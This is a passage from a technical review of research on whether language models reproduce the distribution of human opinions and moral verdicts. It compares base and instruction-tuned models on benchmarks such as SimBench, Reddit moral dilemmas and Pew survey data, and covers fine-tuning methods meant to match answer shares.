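Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model matched the majority judgment. GaMS models are Slovene-centered versions of Google's Gemma.

| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
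| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| GaMS 12B | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 88.0 |

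About three items separate the top three models, so their order means little. Gemma 12B's overall score is low mostly because it did no better than chance on utilitarianism.

Three annotators, like the small groups of labelers in Pavlovic and Poesio's study, are too few to show how the public divides. Their majority can also differ from the public's. If 70% of people would call an action wrong, at least two of three randomly chosen people will not call it wrong 22% of the time. The annotators in this study agreed on 88.1% of judgments, so the panel split on roughly one item in six. On those items, a model that disagrees with the majority label may still agree with a large part of the public.

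### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked annotators and models to choose reasons from fixed lists in three of the domains. The annotators' and models' reasons differed most in deontology. In one item, the question is whether someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators chose the reason that it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose the reason that it was morally wrong.

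That pattern held across the whole domain. Annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, for 37.9% of their reasons, while the three commercial models chose "morally wrong" for 57.0% and the open models for 55.8%. When annotators named a principle behind a deontology verdict, they most often named keeping promises (26.9%), which the models cited much less. On commonsense items, annotators and models both cited harm most, but the commercial models cited respectfulness more than annotators did (25.7% against 18.4%).

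The importance of this difference is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles two judges both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. On commonsense items, the overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. The commercial models had an overlap of 0.69 with one another. So people don't share reasons very closely either, and the models are unusual mainly in how alike they are. The five annotators share a broadly Central European background, which may limit how well they represent people elsewhere. A model's stated reason also isn't evidence of how it reached its verdict.

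The models also ranked differently on verdicts than on reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same majority agreement as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its mix of reasons was substantially further from the annotators'. Gemma 12B had the lowest majority agreement of the seven models, but its mix of reasons was relatively close to the annotators', partly because the reasons score leaves out utilitarianism. With three annotators per item, the study couldn't test how well models match the spread of verdicts.

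### Reddit's verdicts, counted one by one

That test needs many judgments of each case. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected these judgments from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gathered 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with the direct replies that clearly blamed or cleared the poster.

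Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral terms. They asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings it never identified as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, answering "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and giving a reason.

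The score is the gap between the share of people who found the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. With only two options, this equals the total variation distance. Russo and colleagues summarize the average gap as 0.25 for GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that combines answers from all the models. The gap for the Claude models is slightly higher in the paper's full results, below.

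| Model | Average gap, temperature 1 | Average gap, temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.38 |
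| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Always the majority's verdict (calculated) | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Exact 50/50 split (calculated) | about 0.25 | – |

The calculated rows come from the distribution of the dilemmas. Russo and colleagues sort them into five bands by the size of the majority, from 50–60% to 90–100%, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. If the average majority in each band is at the band's midpoint, a model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 0.05 in the clearest band and 0.45 in the most divided one. A model that always splits its answers evenly is off by 0.45 in the clearest band and 0.05 in the most divided. Both average 0.25 across the five bands. The GPT models' average is therefore about what either of these crude strategies would get, and most of the other models do worse than both.

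The models matched people well when at least 90% gave the same verdict, and their errors were concentrated where people disagreed. In the most divided dilemmas, the average gap was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel, while predicting an even split would have given a gap of only about 0.05. Even the best models often settled on one verdict in these dilemmas, usually "acceptable". Random sampling would produce an average gap of about 0.10 between two sets of 32 answers from the same evenly divided population, which accounts for less than a third of the GPT models' gap.

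The human verdicts also have limits. They come from Reddit users who chose to comment on a particular post, and Russo and colleagues note that the forum's users tend to be comfortable sharing personal experiences online. These users judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings, so a detail lost in the retelling could change a verdict. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender didn't help, as these versions had gaps of 0.27 and 0.29.

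### Fewer values, and a prompt that adds more

Russo and colleagues also compared people's and models' reasons. A classifier extracted 3,783 different expressions of moral values from their explanations, and the researchers grouped these into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

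They then tried a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each answer, they randomly drew a small set of values, such as three with weights, from those that people tend to cite on the dilemma's topic, and told the model to judge by them. The verdicts vary more because each answer starts from different values. The average gap fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. Profiles built from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad categories, gave no improvement.

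The result is promising but probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers built the profiles from the human explanations in the dataset they tested on, so the prompts contained information about the people whose verdicts the model had to match. The final gap of 0.05 in the most divided dilemmas, down from 0.31, also looks too small. With 32 independent answers, even a model with exactly the right probability would miss an evenly split human result by about 0.07 on average. Those dilemmas may have had more judgments than average, or the answers may not have been independent.

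### An order that changes with temperature

None of these moral benchmarks publishes both majority agreement and a distributional score for the same models, so none reports a reversal in model rankings. However, readers can infer one from the two temperature columns in the Reddit results.

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same verdict every time. On a dilemma that people split 90/10, its gap is 0.10 if it sides with the majority and 0.90 if it doesn't. A model that always sided with the majority would average about 0.25 over the whole set, and any gap above that comes from siding with the minority. The temperature 0 column therefore roughly measures majority agreement, with large majorities counting more than small ones.

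At temperature 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the worst of the ten models, at 0.41. At temperature 1, where a model's answers can vary, its gap is 0.29, smaller than those of Qwen 1.5 72B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DBRX Instruct. These five models seem to pick the majority's verdict more reliably than Sonnet does, while Sonnet's mix of verdicts comes closer to people's.

The margins at temperature 1 are only 0.02 to 0.05, and because of the weighting, Sonnet might just have disagreed with a few very large majorities. A count of how often each model's most frequent verdict matched the majority's would show whether the ranking flip is real. If it is, the flip can occur without a base model, because Sonnet, Haiku and DBRX Instruct are all tuned.

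## October 2025: SimBench measures when tuning helps and when it hurts

On Russo and colleagues' Reddit dilemmas, tuned models matched people closely when nearly everyone agreed but poorly when people were divided. The study included no base models, so it couldn't show whether tuning was the cause. *SimBench*, published by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues in October 2025, compares base and tuned models at different levels of human disagreement. Tuning brought models closer to people's answer distributions on questions with a clear consensus and moved them further away on the most divided ones.

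### Twenty datasets and one score

Hu and colleagues converted 20 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions for which the share of people who chose each answer is known. The datasets include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, the Moral Machine, personality tests, general-knowledge quizzes, choices between gambles, ratings of jokes, and regional surveys such as Afrobarometer. The participants come from more than 130 countries, and eight of the datasets use representative samples.

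The benchmark has two parts. One contains 7,167 questions, each scored against the answers of everyone who responded. The other contains 6,343 pairings of a survey question with a demographic group, such as people aged 30 to 49, and uses questions on which groups' answers differ most. Each prompt describes the people whose answers the model should predict. A model's overall score is its average over the two parts.

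The score compares a model's total variation distance from people with that of an even split over the options, U:

S(P, Q) = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The score therefore has the reference point needed to address Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' objection.

The formula fails when people split evenly, because TV(P, U) is then 0. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average of TV(P, U) over the whole dataset. An even guess therefore scores 0 on the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily on each question. The table shows this for an invented two-question dataset, using the base and tuned models from the first worked example.

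| Model | People split 60/30/10 | People split 95/4/1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, 35/40/25 | 43 | −36 | 4 |
| Tuned model, 99/1/0 | 12 | 91 | 51 |
| Even guess | 40 | −40 | 0 |

The tuned model scores better overall, although the base model scores better on the divided question. If the dataset had enough divided questions, the base model would score better overall.

A score of 100 is also out of reach on some datasets. The gambles have about 17 human answers per question. If the true split were 50/50, a sample that small would miss it by about 0.10 on average, so a model that gave exactly the true shares would still lose points.

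Hu and colleagues scored 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, meaning it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and people's actual answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. The best models did well on surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on moral dilemmas and gambles. On tests of manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and taste in jokes, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess.

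### The point where the gain from tuning runs out

To isolate the effect of tuning, Hu and colleagues subtracted the scores of 13 base models from those of their tuned versions. They grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers and averaged the differences in each group. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points where people nearly agreed. The gain fell almost in a straight line as disagreement rose (r = −0.942), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that.

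An entropy of 0.8 represents fairly ordinary disagreement, such as a 76/24 split on a yes/no question or a 55/25/15/5 split on a four-option question. The 60/30/10 split in the worked example has an entropy of 0.82, almost exactly at the crossover.

The correlation of −0.942 describes averages over many questions, and single questions are much less predictable. A regression on individual questions that also accounts for the dataset and the model explains only about 17% of the variation in total variation distance. In that regression, going from complete consensus to an even split lowers the distance between a base model's answers and people's by 0.245, and raises it by 0.10 for a tuned model.

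The regression's fitted lines also give a crossover, the entropy above which tuning stops helping, for each of the nine pairs it includes. The crossover is about 0.67 for OLMo 2 13B, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.82 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.86 for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures are rough because the regression assumes one slope for all base models and another for all tuned models. They suggest that tuning usually helps up to higher levels of disagreement in larger models.

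Base models' answers get closer to people's as people become more divided, but the census study showed that an even guess does too. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that base models know anything about divided questions. Their overall scores are better evidence. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 15.90, which is clearly better than guessing but not by much.

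Some of the tuned models' gain on consensus questions may come from answering factual questions correctly. One general-knowledge question is whether Emily Dickinson is an example of a famous poet. If most people answer correctly, a model that also does so will match them, even if it can't predict opinions. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the slopes are still opposite when the regression compares questions within the same dataset.

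### Large tuned models win overall

The full results include 13 base models that have an instruction-tuned version of the same size. These are presumably the 13 pairs used for the crossover result. The table gives their overall scores.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gain from tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
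| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |

The tuned version scores better in seven pairs, all with at least 12 billion parameters. The base version scores better in the other six, which have at most 13 billion. In the 2024 pairs, by contrast, the base model was almost always closer to people. The largest of those pairs with a published size had only 13 billion parameters, so model size could explain part of the difference.

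Hu and colleagues also scored OLMo 2 at intermediate stages of tuning, which the 2024 studies didn't separate. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, and the second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| OLMo 2 | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
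| 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The scores suggest that preference training is not the main cause of the damage, because all three models lose more from supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowers the 7B model's score further but raises the scores of the two larger models. The 13B model drops 34 points and then recovers 30, a swing so abrupt that it may come from how the model writes percentages after supervised fine-tuning.

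*SimBench* doesn't report majority agreement, so it can't show a reversal between that score and a distributional one. Its closest measure is a rank correlation, which measures whether a model orders the options by popularity as people do. For the eight tuned models compared, it gives almost the same ranking as total variation distance. The comparison leaves out base models, for which the two scores are most likely to disagree.

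### Covering every answer or seeking the best one

Hu and colleagues attribute the crossover to a difference in what the two kinds of training optimize. Training a model to predict text amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of real text and Q is the model's. This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that does occur, so a base model learns to give some probability to any text that might. Researchers call this objective mass-covering.

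Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalizes moving too far from the starting model. With this penalty, training minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, KL(Q‖T), where T is a target distribution that favors highly rated answers. Omitting some of T's answers adds little to this divergence if the remaining ones are highly rated, so the objective is mode-seeking. If the target is 60/30/10 and a model puts all its probability on the first option, the mass-covering divergence, KL(T‖Q), is infinite, while the mode-seeking one is 0.51.

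This account is incomplete for multiple-choice questions. Both divergences are zero when the model copies the target exactly, and a network can produce any split over a few option letters. So the direction of the divergence can't by itself make a model collapse onto one answer. The target probably matters more. If B is the starting model's distribution, r(y) is the rating of answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty, the target is:

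T(y) ∝ B(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the starting model matches people exactly at 60/30/10, the first answer is rated one point higher than the other two, and β is 0.25. The training target multiplies the first answer's share by about 55 before rescaling, which gives 99/1/0. A steady preference for one answer is therefore enough to produce the near-certainty that text-davinci-003 showed in OpinionQA, even if training reaches the target exactly. The crossover fits either version of the account, because SimBench compares finished models and doesn't vary the training objective.

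### Two effects in opposite directions

Tuning narrows a model's answers and also teaches it to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the normalized entropy of the model's predicted distribution. The analysis uses two regressions, both controlling for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers.

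The first regression estimates that tuning lowers the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The second estimates that, among models with the same tuning status, an extra unit of entropy goes with 15.60 more points. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points (the product is inexact because the published inputs are rounded). The second regression also gives a direct effect of +6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to better instruction-following, so the total effect is +4.72 points.

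This supports the claim that narrower answers hurt tuned models, but the figures are rough. The analysis gives one average for effects that range from −24 to +15 points across the 13 pairs, and their simple average is only +1.5. It also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question. A model that spreads its answers more should gain where people are divided and lose where they agree, so a single slope of 15.60 can't capture the difference seen in the crossover.

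*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of a model's predictions, in this case on ordinary text. Tuning also made models worse at predicting real text, and both effects were stronger in larger models. Yet on SimBench, large tuned models do best compared with their base versions, the opposite of what we would expect if only narrower answers mattered. The way Hu and colleagues obtained the answers may be a large part of the reason.

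### Base and tuned models answered in different ways

Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones. Stated percentages usually match distributions better, so the measured gain from tuning includes the effect of switching methods.

To justify the choice, Hu and colleagues scored several tuned models on both their stated percentages and their token probabilities. The stated percentages scored higher for every model, and the token probabilities often scored far below a guess that splits evenly across the answers. Base models did reasonably well on token probabilities.

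This check shows that token probabilities would have been a poor way to measure what tuned models know about people, and that the tuned models' overall wins depend on the method. If Hu and colleagues had used token probabilities for everything, many of the tuned models would have scored far below 0 and, as in 2024, lost to base versions that scored above 0.

Hu and colleagues didn't test base models that stated percentages, so the check doesn't show whether tuned models would still do better if both kinds did so. The prompt also contained no example questions, which may have put the base models at a disadvantage. Adding one had raised davinci's score in OpinionQA.

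The mediation analysis has the same weakness. SimBench's main results use stated percentages for every tuned model and token probabilities for every base model, so no regression on those results can separate the effect of tuning from that of the elicitation method. Some of the +6.46 direct effect may come from the method. The indirect effect of −1.74 is probably too small for cases where tuned models choose an option themselves, because tuning reduces the entropy of token probabilities much more than that of stated percentages.

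Grief-Albert and colleagues made the missing comparison on a much smaller scale. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on their 59 economic questions, for the public as a whole and for each of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. Each model gave 100 free-text answers to each question in one test and stated percentages in the other. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers, and lower is better.

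| Model | Free-text answers, base / tuned | Stated percentages, base / tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.236 / 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.278 / 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.223 / 0.185 |

Giving every answer equal probability results in a distance of 0.271. Base models do better in all three comparisons on free-text answers, while tuned models do better in two of three on stated percentages. The tuned 7B model does slightly worse than its base version in the third because of its results for named groups. Its distance was much lower than the base model's for the public as a whole (0.175 against 0.235) but much higher for very conservative people (0.370 against 0.268).

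These figures give a rough estimate of how much the mixed design inflates the gain from tuning. When the base version of Olmo 3 32B answers in free text and the tuned version states percentages, roughly as in SimBench, the tuned model leads by 0.089. When both state percentages, it leads by 0.038. For Qwen3 14B, the lead falls from 0.050 to 0.023. In both cases the lead shrinks by more than half but doesn't disappear.

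The estimate is limited because it uses free-text answers rather than token probabilities and covers a single Pew poll on economic inequality. The model that sorted the free-text answers into the survey's options agreed with a human annotator only 74% of the time. Still, the direction of the results is plausible. Base and tuned models of the same size contain similar information about public opinion, but large tuned models state it somewhat more accurately, and base models give a mix of answers much closer to that of people.

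SimBench compares a base model's own spread of answers with a tuned model's estimate of how other people answer, so the tuned model's loss beyond 0.8 means that even these estimates are too narrow or otherwise wrong on very divided questions. If both models had to answer for themselves, the crossover would probably come at a lower level of disagreement.

### A model trained on people's choices

SimBench also tests Centaur, a Llama 3.1 70B model that researchers trained further on Psych-101, a large collection of transcripts from psychology experiments, and Minitaur, its smaller counterpart based on Llama 3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues classed both with the base models, which they scored on token probabilities.

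| Llama 3.1 | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Trained on experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | 14.50 (Minitaur) |
| 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | 8.54 (Centaur) |

Instruction tuning and Centaur's training on people's choices both improved on the 70B base model, but on different questions. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, and its advantage shrank as disagreement grew. Centaur was weaker on consensus questions but improved as people became more divided. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on people's choices preserves a base model's ability to spread its answers, and they suggest that better simulators will need to combine the two approaches.

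The comparison is less clear at 8 billion parameters, where Minitaur beats the instruction-tuned version by almost 15 points. Minitaur also beats the larger Centaur, although larger models generally score higher. A score that rises with disagreement isn't impressive in itself, because the dataset-wide denominator makes the score of an even guess rise too. Centaur's overall gain of 7 points over its base model is better evidence that the training taught it something, since Hu and colleagues presumably questioned both in the same way.

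A second study agrees that training on experiments helps. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, scored models on Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability a model gives to the response each person actually made:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log Q(responseᵢ)

Lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. When many people answer the same question, a model gets the lowest average NLL by matching the human distribution, giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average effect size of 0.28 (the difference divided by the standard deviation).

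### Newer models and the limits of the finding

Binz and colleagues also come closest to a replication on newer models, and their results favor base models more strongly than SimBench's do. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models using the same log-likelihood measure. The base version won almost every direct comparison. Instruction tuning worsened the match by an average effect size of 0.11, and training for step-by-step reasoning worsened it by 0.14. These effects were small but appeared in every model family and every kind of experiment.

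The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, even though the base models have improved from one generation to the next:

| Qwen generation | Average loss from instruction tuning (effect size) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Binz and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5 72B was the most human-like model overall. In SimBench, the tuned version scored twice as high as the base version. The two results are compatible because Binz and colleagues measured the probability of each response directly instead of asking for percentages.

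Binz and colleagues also checked whether tuned models do worse only because their answers are too concentrated. If so, tuning would leave the model's top answer unchanged, and that answer would match at least as large a share of human responses as before. The share was lower after tuning. Because the best single guess about a group's responses is usually the most common one, this result also matters for majority agreement. It suggests that tuned models don't always make up for a poor distributional score by finding the popular answer more often, at least in psychology experiments. The losses there were largest on reasoning and language tasks.

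The evidence for the crossover is narrower, covering 13 pairs from four families of openly available models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The newest models anywhere in SimBench date from spring 2025. The version of *SimBench* published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives the same main scores, and a search found no SimBench scores for models released in 2026.

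Grief-Albert and colleagues report one result for a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the economic questions, its stated percentages were 0.142 away from people's, closer than those of any of the six open models. By SimBench's formula, that is a score of about 48, which isn't comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.80. SimBench contains much harder material than Pew questions, and the best models it tests reach about 60 on OpinionQA. There is also no way to tell how much tuning contributed, since Anthropic hasn't released a base version of Opus 4.6.

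## 2025 to 2026: Models trained to match answer distributions

In principle, one model can do perfectly on both majority agreement and distributional scores. If it gave every answer exactly the share that people give it, its total variation distance would be 0 and it would rank the modal answer first on every question. Starting in 2025, several research groups trained models directly on people's answer shares, mostly so the models could stand in for polls. Their results show how well one model can do on both scores.

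### Flattening a model's answers or retraining it

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta. Jo split 1,506 OpinionQA questions into 70% for fine-tuning, 15% for picking the best version and 15% for a final test. The fine-tuning rewarded the model for giving each option letter a probability equal to the share of Pew respondents who chose that option. For comparison, Jo also tried changing only the temperature, which spreads out or concentrates a model's probabilities without retraining it.

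| Version of the model | Mean Wasserstein distance from people | Human answers it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 0.22 | none |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 | those to the training questions |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 | those to every question, including the one being scored |
| Fine-tuned, on held-out questions | 0.13 | those to the training and validation questions |

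Changing the temperature doesn't affect which option a model ranks first, so the first three versions in the table have the same majority agreement, even though their distance from people's answers falls by half. Pavlovic and Poesio saw only modest effects when they varied the sampling temperature, but unlike Jo, they didn't fit it to the human answers.

An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. People again split 60/30/10. One tuned model gives 90/9/1, so its top answer matches the majority, and another gives 9/90/1. The base model from the earlier example gives 35/40/25.

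| Model | Majority agreement at any temperature | Total variation distance at T = 1 | At T = 3 | At a very high T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned, right answer on top | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Tuned, wrong answer on top | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Base, left at T = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | – | – |

At a temperature of 1, the first tuned model beats the base model on majority agreement but loses to it on distance. At a temperature of 3, it beats the base model on both. The tuned model whose top answer is wrong never does better than an even split, because temperature can only help it by flattening its distribution. Jo capped the temperature at 10 for this reason.

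The example also suggests caution in interpreting the drop from 0.22 to 0.17. Any model's answers approach an even split as the temperature rises, so a single well-chosen temperature should do about as well as guessing an even split, even if the model's answers contain no information about public opinion. Jo doesn't report the score for an even split.

Jo also doesn't report majority agreement, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning improved the model's top answers. The distance of 0.13 doesn't show whether it did, because the separate temperatures reached 0.11 without changing any top answers. But the fine-tuned model reached 0.13 on questions whose answers it had never seen, while the separate temperatures can't be used without those answers.

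### Side effects outside the survey

Jo then tested the fine-tuned model on MMLU, the knowledge test with correct answers. Accuracy fell and entropy rose on almost all of the 15 topics Jo plots. Accuracy depends only on which letter the model ranks first, so the training must have changed some of the model's top answers as well as flattening its probabilities. Jo guesses that training on option letters confused the model about letters in general. The model's free-text replies to eight ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story, showed no clear change.

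Jo also fine-tuned the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where the target is the distribution of short answers that 100 people gave. This had nearly the opposite effect. MMLU accuracy rose, but the model cut off about one story in three and told jokes without the punchline.

These results come from one very small model, and the free-text comparison relies on Jo's own reading of the replies. They still show that a model can get better at matching opinion shares while getting worse at questions with a right answer, a decline that a study reporting only distances would miss.

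### SubPOP: training on thousands of poll questions

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on much more data. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't use. For each question, it gives the share of people who chose each answer in 22 groups, such as Southerners, Muslims and people earning under $30,000. The researchers tested the models on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which Pew doesn't run.

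Each training example contains a group and a question. Training minimizes the mass-covering divergence, KL(P‖Q), where P is the group's answer distribution and Q is the model's. Suh and colleagues started from base models because earlier work had found them better at this task.

The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers, where lower is better. The researchers tried several prompts before training, and the table uses the one that named the group in a question-and-answer format.

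| Model | OpinionQA, before / after training | General Social Survey, before / after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 / 0.106 | 0.206 / 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 / 0.102 | 0.196 / 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 / 0.096 | 0.187 / 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 / 0.094 | 0.160 / 0.096 |
| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| A resampled set of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

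Before training, Llama 2 7B was barely better than a guess spread evenly across the answer options, as the census study would predict. After training, all four models were clearly better. Suh and colleagues report that their method reduced the distance from human answers on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best competing method, but the reduction calculated from their published distances is 32% to 40%.

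The models also improved for groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. For these groups, Llama 2 7B closed about 43% of the gap between its starting distance and the resampling floor, compared with about 47% for the 22 training groups.

Suh and colleagues ran one test on a tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat. It started at 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than guessing evenly across the answers, because it put high probability on a single letter such as "A". After the same training it scored 0.109, close to the base version's 0.106. The gap was larger on the General Social Survey, where it scored 0.148 and the base version 0.121. Much of the damage that tuning does to a model's answer distribution is therefore reversible, at least for poll questions.

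Suh and colleagues don't report how often the trained models' top answer was the group's modal answer, and it can't be worked out from the distances alone. A model can rank a wrong option first only if its total variation distance from the group's answers is at least half the modal answer's lead over that option. A model less than 0.15 away from a 60/30/10 split therefore always has the right top answer, but for a 48/46/6 split the threshold is 0.01. If SubPOP's distances run from 0 to 1, as their size suggests, then a distance of 0.10 on a four-option question guarantees the right top answer only when that answer leads by more than 60 points, which is rare on contentious questions. They didn't test the trained models' general abilities either.

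### The most popular answer as a training target

In the SubPOP study, Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions in two ways, using either each group's full answer shares or only its most popular answer, as if everyone had chosen it. Without this training, the model's distance from the groups' answer distributions on OpinionQA was 0.173. Training on the full shares lowered it to 0.106, but training on the most popular answer lowered it only to 0.163. Teaching the model the most popular answer therefore did very little to improve its match with the distribution. It should have raised majority agreement, but the study doesn't report whether it did.

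The second comparison includes both scores. Suh and colleagues rebuilt the method from *Modular Pluralism*, which uses small models trained on different communities' writing to guide a larger tuned model, and tested it on the same OpinionQA questions.

| Method | Top answer matches the group's modal answer | Wasserstein distance from the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model prompted with the group's name | 27.3% | 0.138 to 0.209, depending on model and prompt |
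| *Modular Pluralism* | 44.4% | 0.285 |
| Even split over the options | no top option | 0.178 |

The two reported scores rank the methods in opposite orders. *Modular Pluralism* picks the most popular answer much more often, but it is further from the groups' distributions than every prompted base model, and further than an equal split across the answers. The paper doesn't identify which prompted setup the 27.3% comes from, but the ranking reverses whichever it was.

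This also isn't a direct comparison between a base model and its own tuned version, because *Modular Pluralism* combines several models and takes its final probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a tuned model. Suh and colleagues attribute the result to both the method's focus on the most probable response and the tendency of tuned models to concentrate on one option, but their experiment can't separate the two. A score of 27.3% is also close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four options, so the prompted base model's better distance is weak evidence of what it had learned.

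### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep a model's outputs varied while making the model easier to direct. Taylor Sorensen also led the 2024 comparison of base models with their tuned versions. The team collected more than 90 tasks that have more than one legitimate answer, drawn from over 40 sources. They include opinion surveys, but also chat preferences, poems in a set form and draws from a random distribution.

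Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by many outputs in random order. The model is scored only on the outputs, much as Centaur was trained only on people's responses in experiments. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it scores best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, such as one person's answers to previous questions. The researchers trained three base models with one pass through about 39,000 examples.

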